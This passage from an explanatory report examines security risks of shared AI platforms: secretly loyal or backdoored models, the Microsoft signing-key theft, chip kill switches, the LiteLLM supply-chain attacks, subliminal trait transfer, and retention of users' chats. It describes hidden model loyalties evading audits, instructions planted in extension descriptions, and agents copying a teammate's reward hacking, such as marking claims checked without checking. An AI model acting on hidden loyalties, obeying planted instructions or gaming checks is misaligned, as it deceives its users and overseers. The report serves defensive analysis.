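So far there is evidence only for parts of this. Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 to favour a principal under specific conditions, and audits that relied on questioning the models missed it. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that hidden behaviour can persist through safety training. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI described this as an unintended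 result of the model identifying xAI as its maker. The episode shows what favouritism could look like in a public product, but it isn't evidence that anyone planted it. Whether current methods can produce a broad secret loyalty is an open question.

One reason for doubt is that a general goal is probably harder to instil than a fixed response. The 250 documents taught a model to associate a phrase with gibberish, whereas a loyal model would have to recognise its principal's interests in situations it had never seen. Critics reply that language models have already learned a great deal about governments, companies and how disloyal employees behave, so a little training might be enough to bring out the role. But pursuing someone's interests consistently over months of varied work differs from playing a familiar role, and only experiments can show by how much.

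Another objection, which recent experiments weaken, is that the training data would look suspicious because it would have to mention the principal and present their interests favourably. In one experiment, a model that favoured the United Kingdom answered general questions, and researchers removed every explicit reference to the country from its answers. Other models trained on those answers still became more favourable to the United Kingdom. However, favouring a country falls far short of planning to help its government.

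The scale of a dominant platform also works against the attacker. If a broadly loyal model misjudged its situation and revealed its loyalty once in a million conversations, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce 100 slips daily. Most would go unnoticed, but users share odd answers, and journalists and competitors look for them.

An operator that wants to favour someone also has easier methods, such as editing the model's standing instructions and undoing the edit later. Training a loyalty into the model makes more sense for an insider who expects colleagues to read those instructions, or for an attacker who wants the behaviour to persist in copies of an open-weight model. These considerations make a broad secret loyalty less likely in the near future, but they are weaker for a government that can compel people to keep quiet.

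The research agenda proposes to settle some of these questions by building test models with artificial loyalties and trying existing detection methods on them. It also calls for research into which attacks are practical and how to remove a loyalty without knowing its trigger. An attacker with access to the training process could also corrupt the monitoring software, so customers may need monitors from an independent supplier. Building test models carries some risk, because instructions for making them would also help an attacker. One suggestion is to publish what researchers learn from the models but not how they made them.

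The agenda advises AI companies to restrict access to training systems even for their own executives, and governments to buy from more than one supplier.

### The stolen Microsoft key

An attacker who controls an operator's login system can gain access without altering a model or a program. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and outside experts that investigated major security failures, describes the clearest example in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). A group of hackers whom investigators link to China got into accounts on Microsoft's hosted email service.

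When someone logs in to a cloud service, its identity system issues a token, a digital pass that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service, for example, checks the signature and opens the mailbox without asking for the password again. Anyone who has the signing key can therefore forge tokens for other users, and a strong password offers no protection because the intruder bypasses the login.

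The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft planned to retire it in March 2021 but postponed this. Staff still had to replace the consumer system's keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. It also had no automatic alarm for keys that were too old, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

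Even so, the key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, because businesses and government agencies used a separate identity system with its own keys. But customers had asked for a single place where their software could look up the valid keys of both systems, and Microsoft provided one without adequately updating the software meant to tell the two kinds of key apart. As a result, the business mail service accepted passes signed with a consumer key.

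Together, the old key and this flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any mailbox on the service worldwide. The victims had separate accounts and their own administrators, but all relied on Microsoft to verify users' identities.

The hackers entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of which were in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They also reached British organisations and four foreign government bodies. The design of the service would not have stopped them from entering mailboxes at more organisations. The number of victims was small because the hackers were selective, which Microsoft attributes partly to their wish to avoid detection.

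The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the break-in. It paid extra for detailed logs of who had opened which mailbox, and its security staff had written their own alert for unusual access. They reported the activity to Microsoft on 16 June 2023. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and realised ten days later that someone was forging authentication tokens.

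Most other victims could not have found this out on their own. Few had the more expensive logs, and Microsoft could not supply past records to the rest because it had never collected them. The Commerce Department learned of its own breach from Microsoft and could not fully reconstruct it. Some people mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, and he learned what had happened from the FBI about a month later.

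The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. If Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, the stolen one would have been useless. If it had kept the two identity systems apart, no business or government mailbox would have been at risk. Other large cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. The same group had also entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, through the computer of an engineer who had joined the company in an acquisition.

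Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider. In September 2023 the company wrote that the hackers had probably taken the key from a file recording a computer crash. It soon found that it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but did not correct its statement until March 2024. The board considered the delay a serious failing, because customers could not judge whether Microsoft had fixed the flaw without knowing what it was.

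A similar theft from an AI operator could expose more than stored conversations, because someone who could impersonate a customer might also be able to give orders to the customer's agents. How much the thief could do would depend on how the operator limits each pass. The Microsoft case also shows that safeguards can disrupt the service they protect. Replacing keys had helped to cause an outage, so Microsoft stopped replacing them to keep its service available, although continuing would have protected its customers' mail.

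### Tracking and shut-off functions in AI chips

AI chips do not normally give their maker this kind of access. Some American lawmakers want chips to at least report their location, because smugglers have moved restricted chips to China. The dispute concerns two functions that people often confuse. A tracking function reports where a chip is, while a kill switch would let someone disable it remotely.

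In May 2025, a bipartisan group of US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would require tracking and leave room for further measures, including remote kill switches, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a lawmaker's proposal from about the same time that would also have restricted a chip's ability to start up.

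China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, suspected that such functions already existed. That summer it summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a backdoor, PC Gamer reported. Nvidia makes the H20, which complies with US export rules, for Chinese data centres. The regulator demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The accusation remains unproven.

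Nvidia answered both governments in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber. He denied that Nvidia's chips have such functions and argued that they never should, noting that hospitals use the chips in scanners and airports use them in radar systems. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government project of the 1990s to build encryption hardware with spare keys for officials. Nvidia prefers software features that the user controls. The company has a commercial interest in this position, since buyers in China and elsewhere may avoid chips that the US government could turn off.

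*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would require exported chips to have a mechanism for checking whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, hardware, or a periodic inspection of the building where the chips are supposed to be. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year to impose the requirement. The quoted passages do not call for a remote kill switch.

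Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks the bill is too weak. Rehman argues that inspections should be random, because owners could move smuggled chips if they knew when to expect one, and that a year is too long to wait. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected to the tracking requirements, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, disputes that. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. The strictest version under discussion would require a chip to signal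 its location when it comes online.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia moved some way towards the lawmakers by announcing that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove each chip's identity and location. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and that its records feed into US government audits. Bloomberg's reporters called the wider overhaul a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The requirement concerns location and does not amount to accepting a kill switch.

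A thief who stole the keys to a tracking system might forge locations or learn where valuable chips are, but one who stole the keys to a shut-off system could stop every chip that obeyed them, including chips in hospitals as well as smuggled ones. That would be the one-platform case from the thousand-firm comparison, but in the chips that many competing AI services depend on. Supporters of a shut-off could reply that it would make stolen chips worthless, which tracking alone does not. Separate keys for small groups of chips would reduce the danger, but someone would still have to store them all, and the Microsoft case shows that even a very large company can lose a key without knowing how.

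Tracking could still lead to control, because a chip that reports to its maker needs a connection, which a later law or software update could put to other uses. China's regulator therefore has reason to remain suspicious even if Nvidia's denial is true. A buyer can test what a chip does today, but has no practical way to inspect all of its billions of transistors or know what a future government will order its maker to install.

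## How malicious code spreads from a shared platform

Suppliers send their users software updates, and an attacker who breaks into a supplier can use those updates to spread malicious code. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because it reaches its victims through software or services they already trust.

In the best-documented case in AI, attackers put password-stealing code into LiteLLM in March and October 2026. LiteLLM is a free program that lets other software call more than 100 language models in one standard format. Some companies run it as their own model gateway, and others build it into their products. It is present in 36 percent of cloud environments, according to *Three's a Crowd*, a report by the cloud security firm Wiz.

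### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The March attack began in a different program, Aqua Security's Trivy, which scans software for known flaws. Trivy often runs inside build systems, which automatically test and publish new versions of a program, and it can read many of the passwords and keys stored there.

In late February, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw took an access key from the Trivy project, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Aqua replaced its keys, but not all at once, and some of the access still worked. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used that access to publish malicious versions of Trivy.

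LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the newest version of Trivy. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the altered scanner exposed a publishing token, a key for uploading new versions of a package. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which Python programs usually fetch their dependencies. LiteLLM suspects in its *Security Update* (2026) that they used a maintainer's account and bypassed the official release process, though some other reports say the build system published the packages.

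The malicious LiteLLM releases were new versions of the real package, as Datadog Security Labs pointed out, so users received them in the course of their normal work. Most malicious packages on PyPI are new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, and the attacker has to wait for someone to make a mistake. The code in the LiteLLM releases collected keys for cloud accounts, databases and AI services and sent them to the attackers. The second version, released 13 minutes after the first, ran whenever Python started, even if nothing on the machine used LiteLLM.

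Many users had LiteLLM only because other AI tools, including the agent framework CrewAI, depend on it. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, and 88 percent of them allowed the malicious versions. If the vendor of the hospital's documentation assistant used one of these packages, the attackers could have obtained the keys the assistant uses to open patient records, though the hospital would have had no reason to know of LiteLLM.

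Engineers discovered the attack because a bug in the malicious code started so many processes that some machines ran out of memory. They traced the crashes to LiteLLM. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and blocked the packages 1 hour and 12 minutes later. Without the bug, the code might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Calculating the exposure

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute. So roughly 46 percent of installations took the newest version automatically. The rest got a particular older version they had specified, a practice called pinning. PyPI estimates the automatic share at 40 to 50 percent.

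The same reasoning gives a general formula:

exposure = install rate × share updating automatically × time to removal

For LiteLLM in March, this is 1,700 × 0.46 × 152, or about 119,000 downloads.

Market concentration increases the install rate. If a package has ten times as many users, ten times as many malicious copies are installed in the same period. Users control the second factor and can bring it close to zero with a waiting period for new packages. The third depends on how quickly somebody notices the malicious code and how quickly the index responds. When TeamPCP compromised Telnyx, a telephone-service package, three days after LiteLLM, PyPI removed the malicious code 3 hours and 42 minutes after it was uploaded.

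When an operator replaces a hosted model for everyone at once, all customers get the new version automatically. Removing a malicious change quickly still limits the harm to each customer, but not the number of customers it reaches.

Sources disagree about the third factor in March, how long the packages were available. LiteLLM wrote that it was about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. Researchers at the software company Sonatype estimated two hours or more, according to The Record's *Supply chain attack hits widely-used AI package, risks impacting thousands of companies*. PyPI's count of 119,000 downloads is hard to reconcile with the shorter period, because over 40 minutes it would be nearly 3,000 a minute, far above the usual rate for all versions together. FutureSearch's figures imply about 1,000 a minute, not very different from PyPI's 780, so the two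 disagree mainly about the length of time. PyPI runs the index and blocked the packages itself, so its longer period is probably right.

### From downloads to victims

The number of downloads is a poor guide to the number of victims. A build system may install the same package hundreds of times a day, and some of the machines that received the code had nothing worth stealing. But a single download on the wrong machine could expose a large company.

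One of the few named victims is Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Unconfirmed reports suggested the breach had also exposed some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. If so, competing AI companies lost information at the same time because they had hired the same supplier.

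In August, the security firm Hudson Rock found an archive of 433,909 stolen files, which it tied to 2,488 business domains, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. That headline overstates LiteLLM's role. SOCRadar examined dated records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 (95 percent) were losing data before the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared on 24 March. The collection had started on 19 March, 18 minutes after the first malicious build of Trivy.

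That leaves 103 organisations whose first recorded exposure could have come from LiteLLM. The true number is probably higher, because the records come from build systems and would tend to miss developers' own computers. Some organisations that had already lost keys through Trivy may have lost more through LiteLLM. SOCRadar, which sells security monitoring, stresses that these are cases of possible exposure and that nobody has confirmed that stolen keys were used in each one.

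Australian police gave a lower figure for the whole campaign when they charged two alleged members of TeamPCP in August. They said that more than 1,000 organisations were potentially compromised and more than 500,000 credentials were stolen, according to *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026). None of these counts can be compared directly with the 119,000 downloads, but they suggest that at most a few thousand organisations were affected.

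The European Commission is a confirmed victim. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers entered through Trivy, which the Commission had received through its normal updates. On 19 March, the attackers took a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts and began searching for more. The Commission's security staff received their first alerts five days later.

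The account supported a web hosting service with many users in the EU's administration. The intruders copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data relating to as many as 71 of them, including at least 29 EU bodies outside the Commission. They did not alter any websites or take them offline. A different criminal group, ShinyHunters, published the data on 28 March. Most of the affected bodies may never have used Trivy, but they shared a hosting service with somebody who did.

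### How stolen keys keep an attack going

Removing a bad package doesn't cancel the keys it has already stolen. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) warns that criminals working with the group are likely to use those keys long after the first break-in. SOCRadar found a broker on the messaging service Telegram offering data from several stages of the campaign.

Some of the keys also let the attackers publish more malicious software. A developer who installs a poisoned tool may maintain another tool and keep its publishing key on the same computer. The attackers take that key, poison the second tool and wait for its users to install it. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, traces hundreds of altered programs to the group, which later automated the process with a worm called Shai-Hulud.

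Whether such an attack grows depends on how many other packages each poisoned package leads to. In a hypothetical example, an average poisoned package exposes publishing keys for 20 other packages, and the attackers use one key in ten before its owner cancels it. Each poisoned package then leads to two more, so one becomes two, then four, then eight. If owners cancelled their keys fast enough to halve the attackers' success, each package would lead to only one more and the attack would stop growing. The spread of a disease has the same threshold of one new case per existing case.

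The worms of the early 2000s, such as Slammer, needed a flaw in every machine they entered. An attack through package updates needs only a publishing key, because the victims' own software fetches and runs the new version. It can also cross from one programming language to another. In May 2026, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud spread malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main index for JavaScript, and two on PyPI, according to LiteLLM. One of these was the official package for using models from the French company Mistral. LiteLLM escaped that time because it contacts Mistral's service directly rather than through the package.

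### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stricter checks. On 21 October that system built, signed and published a malicious version of LiteLLM.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when someone at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file and noted that they had to cancel the key, but never did. An attacker used the key on 10 October. The tool held a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the service where the company keeps its code, and this token gave the attacker control over all the company's projects.

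Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to release fixes more often, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. A two-person rule can therefore fail when one attacker holds both people's tokens. Wang adds that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the stricter rule anyway.

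The signature on the release was genuine because LiteLLM's own system had produced it. A signed provenance record, which shows where software came from and how its makers built it, would have correctly identified that system. Pinning also protected some users less than it had in March. At that time, the official container image, a ready-to-run copy of LiteLLM with all its dependencies, was safe because it used fixed versions. In October, the attacker published malicious images too. Customers on the private enterprise release were not affected.

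The malicious package was on PyPI for 103 minutes. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*), or about 480 a minute, compared with 780 in March. If the usual install rate was still 1,700 a minute, the share of installs that updated automatically had dropped from 46 to 28 percent. Users may have become more careful after March, but LiteLLM's popularity may also have changed.

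Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon keys gave access to. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this release. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and others could still carry out such attacks after the arrests in August.

### Model files and extensions

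Models can carry malicious code too. A model's weights are numbers, but some older file formats can also hold program instructions that run when someone opens the file. Newer formats such as safetensors store the numbers without any instructions, but some models still come with separate program files that users must run to use the model.

Under the exposure formula, a poisoned model file would probably spread more slowly than a poisoned package, because few users download a new copy of a model every day. But it could last longer, because the repository can delete its own copy but can't recall copies users have already downloaded. Developers also publish adapted versions of popular models under new names, and people who use those versions may never see a warning about the original.

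Malicious code spreads faster through extensions, which are add-ons that let an assistant or a code editor do something new, such as search a mailbox or run tests. Many extensions update automatically, and they often have the same access to files and accounts as the person using them. According to Wiz, TeamPCP's campaign included code-editor extensions from Checkmarx, another security company.

An assistant's extension also comes with a written description, which the model reads to decide when to use the extension. A dishonest maker could put instructions to the model in that description. A scanner that looks for malicious programs might miss them because they are written in ordinary language. Whether the attack works depends on how the model responds. If thousands of organisations use the same model, a description that misleads it in one of them will probably mislead it in many others.

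A flaw in a shared component can put many extensions at risk without any malicious code. In April 2026, the firm OX Security warned that part of Anthropic's software kit for MCP, a standard for connecting assistants to other programs, would run any command it received. LiteLLM had built the kit into its gateway and had to make its own fix, although an attacker would have needed a valid key to exploit the flaw there.

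### Thompson's compiler and AI coding assistants

Someone who receives a suspicious package can read its source code if the makers publish it, but that may not be enough to tell whether the package is safe. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

Thompson's example is a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. A dishonest programmer could change the compiler so that it recognises the program that checks users' passwords and adds a secret password to it. The secret password would not appear in the password program's source code, but anyone who read the compiler's source code could find the change.

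To hide it, the programmer adds a second change. A compiler is itself a program, and its makers normally use the existing version to translate the next one. The second change makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the new version. The programmer translates this compiler once, then deletes both changes from the source. The source code is now clean, but the compiler still adds the secret password and copies both changes into every later version. Thompson concluded that reading a program's source code is no protection when the tools that process it are untrustworthy.

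An AI coding assistant resembles the compiler in some ways. Many organisations use the same one, so a single corrupted assistant could put flaws into thousands of unrelated programs. An assistant's weights are even harder to read than machine code. A corrupted assistant, like a secretly loyal model, might also be able to affect the successors it helps build.

Unlike a compiler, which produces machine code that almost nobody reads, a coding assistant produces source code. A programmer can read it, test it, or ask another company's assistant to check it. If reviewers catch nine out of ten planted flaws, then for every flaw an attacker gets into a product, reviewers catch about nine others. This protection weakens as programmers accept more code without reading it. The flaws that reviewers catch might also attract little suspicion, because assistants make accidental mistakes that look the same.

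The self-copying step is also much harder for an assistant. Thompson's compiler inserts exact instructions that work the same way every time. A corrupted assistant would have to alter the next model's training data or training software, get the change past the company's other checks, and rely on training to produce the intended behaviour. Souly and colleagues saw one of their planted behaviours slowly weaken as training on clean text continued, so even a successful change might not last through many generations.

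A compiler is also easier to check than a language model. It gives the same output each time for the same input, so a suspect compiler can be tested against an independent one. A language model can give two different and equally good answers to the same request, so a difference between two assistants is not in itself a sign of tampering.

Thompson's argument therefore applies well to the problem of trusting a tool that nobody can fully inspect, but less well to a hidden flaw that copies itself forever. Today, an attacker can reach many companies more easily through the package updates that their build systems install automatically.

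### Traits that pass from one model to another

Models can also pass on tendencies that nobody programmed. These tendencies change how a model answers, but they are not malicious code because they contain no instructions and cannot steal a key or open a file.

The usual route is distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher a harmless trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that didn't fit the required format and trained a student on the remaining numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

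Undesirable traits could pass to students the same way. Another teacher had learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, often gave hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with sinister associations from its lists of numbers. Students trained on the rest still gave such answers to nearly 10 percent of open-ended questions, compared with under 1 percent for students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers.

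The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model or from very closely matched ones. When Cloud and colleagues paired models with different starting weights, the trait usually did not pass. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why.

Let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix *J* describe how the model's outputs change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from those of the base model by about *Jd*. The student starts as a copy of the base model. One small training step that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, moves its weights in the direction *JᵀJd*. To see whether this is also the direction in which the teacher moved, multiply the two together:

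*dᵀ*(*JᵀJd*) = |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The result is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it, whatever the training examples are about. If the student had started from different weights, *d* would describe changes to weights that have different functions in the student, and the argument would no longer hold. The calculation covers only one small step and does not predict how strong the trait will become.

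Later work has questioned how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional numbers. If this is right, companies that retrain all of a model's weights face less risk. The explanation is hard to check on the OpenAI models that showed the effect most reliably, because OpenAI does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works.

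Many commercial uses of distillation also don't meet the condition of a shared base model. Companies often distil a large model into a smaller one, and models of different sizes have different starting weights. A company that copies a competitor's model by training on its answers usually wouldn't meet the condition either. The company's model would still pick up whatever the answers openly express, but someone reading the answers could look for that.

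The danger is greater among models from one family. An operator may use one version of a model to write training examples for another version with the same base. Separate companies may adapt the same open-weight model and then train on each other's outputs. With so much open-weight spending going to Kimi, this could easily happen without either company knowing. Removing suspicious words from the examples would not reliably prevent this, because the trait does not depend on them. Using a model from another family to write the examples would probably work better.

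### How cheating could spread between agents

Agents can also influence each other while they work, without any training. A language model's answers depend on the text it is given, and an agent in a team reads what its teammates write. In reward hacking, a model cheats by getting credit for a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a weakness in the test. An agent that reads how a teammate did this may copy the method.

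Copying a teammate's cheating does not involve malicious code either, and it differs from the transfer of traits through distillation because the agent's behaviour changes through what it reads, while its weights stay the same. Cloud and colleagues found that a student model did not pick up its teacher's trait when it only read the teacher's numbers, without training on them. Starting again with fresh agents that have not seen the cheating should stop it, unless they can read the example in shared notes or old messages. If a model acquired a trait through distillation, its operator would have to train it further or replace it.

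A dominant platform could make the problem worse by letting agents from many organisations exchange work and messages in one place. A hospital's billing agent might see an insurer's agent mark a claim as checked without checking it, and start doing the same. Neither organisation would find an intruder or an altered file, and cancelling every access key would not stop the behaviour.

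## Surveillance of users through one platform

A platform can expose its users even if its software has no flaws and nobody has tampered with its model. Most AI services keep a copy of users' inputs for some time, and that copy is useful to the operator's staff, the police, opposing lawyers and thieves.

### One prompt's journey

Suppose the vendor of the hospital's documentation assistant uses OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software call OpenAI's models. The assistant first sends OpenAI the recording of a consultation to transcribe. It then sends the transcript and the patient's medication list, and asks for a note.

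Both requests travel encrypted. According to OpenAI's current terms for developers, Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, decrypts requests to OpenAI's US and European regional addresses. Cloudflare's systems, as well as OpenAI's, can then read the words.

OpenAI keeps no copy of audio sent for transcription. But when the transcript of a patient's words is sent in a request for a note, OpenAI by default stores the request in an abuse monitoring log, which holds prompts, answers and the results of automated checks for up to 30 days. OpenAI can keep these records longer if the law requires it or if it considers this reasonably necessary to prevent harm. If the assistant also uses an outside tool, the tool's maker receives data and handles it under its own rules.

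Terms differ a good deal between products, even within one company. The table combines the developer terms with OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, its help page on consumer data, and *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, a summary by its chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025).

| OpenAI product | How long OpenAI normally keeps content |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
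| ChatGPT, temporary chat | Up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days |
| API, default terms | Up to 30 days in the abuse log; some features store data until the customer deletes it |
| API, zero data retention | Not kept after the request, with exceptions |

A doctor who pastes a consultation into a personal ChatGPT account leaves a record with no fixed deletion date, while the hospital's official assistant may leave none. Personal users also have to check their settings if they don't want OpenAI to train models on their chats, whereas OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer agrees.

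Zero data retention requires OpenAI's approval, and some features, such as stored files, don't support it. Even when it applies, encrypted working data can stay on a machine for up to 24 hours. If an automated check flags an image as suspected child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for specific models, with written notice. It may then keep encrypted logs that its staff do not read unless the law requires it. In cases of severe risk, it may instead let staff read whatever its classifiers flag. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has let customers with highly confidential data apply for an exemption from human review.

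AI agents expose more user data than chatbots do. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a discussion among companies and civil society groups in which a technologist listed what a connected assistant may see: private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login details. Users often don't know how much access they have given. Whether a government can get this material depends on whether the company stores it and can link it to a person, so product design largely determines what the police can later ask for.

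### Why operators keep logs

An attacker can divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. Aleah Houze of OpenAI gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A system that keeps no record of a request after answering it can't link the two conversations.

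Anthropic gave this reason for requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk if competitors did not follow, which makes its explanation more credible. But the rule shows how one operator's decision can change the exposure of every business that uses a model, including those that chose it because their data would not be kept.

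OpenAI thinks it can detect the same patterns without holding readable logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system in which the customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across conversations and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer can see the full alert and decide whether to share more.

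If this works as described, it weakens the argument that safety requires the operator to keep a readable archive. But software that OpenAI designed still has to read the content, so the customer is trusting the design. Stronger options are to process data in hardware that keeps it unreadable to the operator or to run a model locally.

Logs can also help in emergencies. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Customers sometimes need logs to protect themselves. Mailbox logs exposed the 2023 Microsoft intrusion, and they did not need to contain any messages to do so. An operator can therefore keep some of the most useful evidence of a break-in without keeping what its users wrote.

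One argument against storing users' chats is that they reveal so much. EFF, a US digital rights group, argues that even chats about holidays and daily habits together give a picture of a person's whole life, and that tens of millions of Americans ask ChatGPT about their health or money. A company can sell stored chats or use them to manipulate people, hackers can steal them, and the police can demand them. People who know this may stop asking questions even when the answers would help them.

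Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different data. Thirty days is long enough to connect most related requests, so keeping a personal chat history until the user remembers to delete it adds little to abuse detection. The history is mainly a convenience for the many people who want an assistant that remembers them.

### How often governments ask

OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) requires US authorities to have a search warrant or its equivalent to get content, such as prompts and uploaded files. A subpoena, which is easier to get, is enough for other account data, such as names and payment details. OpenAI tells users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional. Agencies can also ask OpenAI to preserve data for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a warrant.

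The numbers come from OpenAI's reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025, and from its *Trust & transparency* page for 2026.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Other account data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Both main categories grew about elevenfold in a year and a half. The number of users grew more slowly. EFF cited over 300 million users in 2025, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* now gives a figure of over a billion weekly users. On these rough figures, content requests rose from about one per 23 million users to one per 7 million, so the rate per user roughly tripled. Police have probably learned that chat records exist and are useful, as they did earlier with search histories.

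In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, and 146 of the 224 requests for other data, covering 307 accounts. It granted only one of the ten emergency requests.

Anthropic's numbers are much smaller. It received no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two for content, covering eight accounts, and 20 for other data. It supplied data in both content cases and in seven of the others. Anthropic has fewer consumer users than OpenAI, which probably explains much of the difference. It also asks agencies to go directly to its business customers where possible, and requests those customers handle don't appear in its figures.

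All these totals exclude US national security requests, because the government allows companies to report them only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 requests in the second half of 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. The true number of requests could be anywhere from zero to more than three times the number of its ordinary content requests. Anthropic, which reports a year late, gave a range of 0 to 99 for 2024.

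The totals also leave out civil lawsuits and what companies send to the authorities on their own initiative. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports with the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. OpenAI (2026) published a procedure for civil subpoenas in April, and one civil case has affected far more conversations than all the reported police requests together.

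### The New York Times orders

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles, and other publishers followed. The publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI says they asked for 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025.

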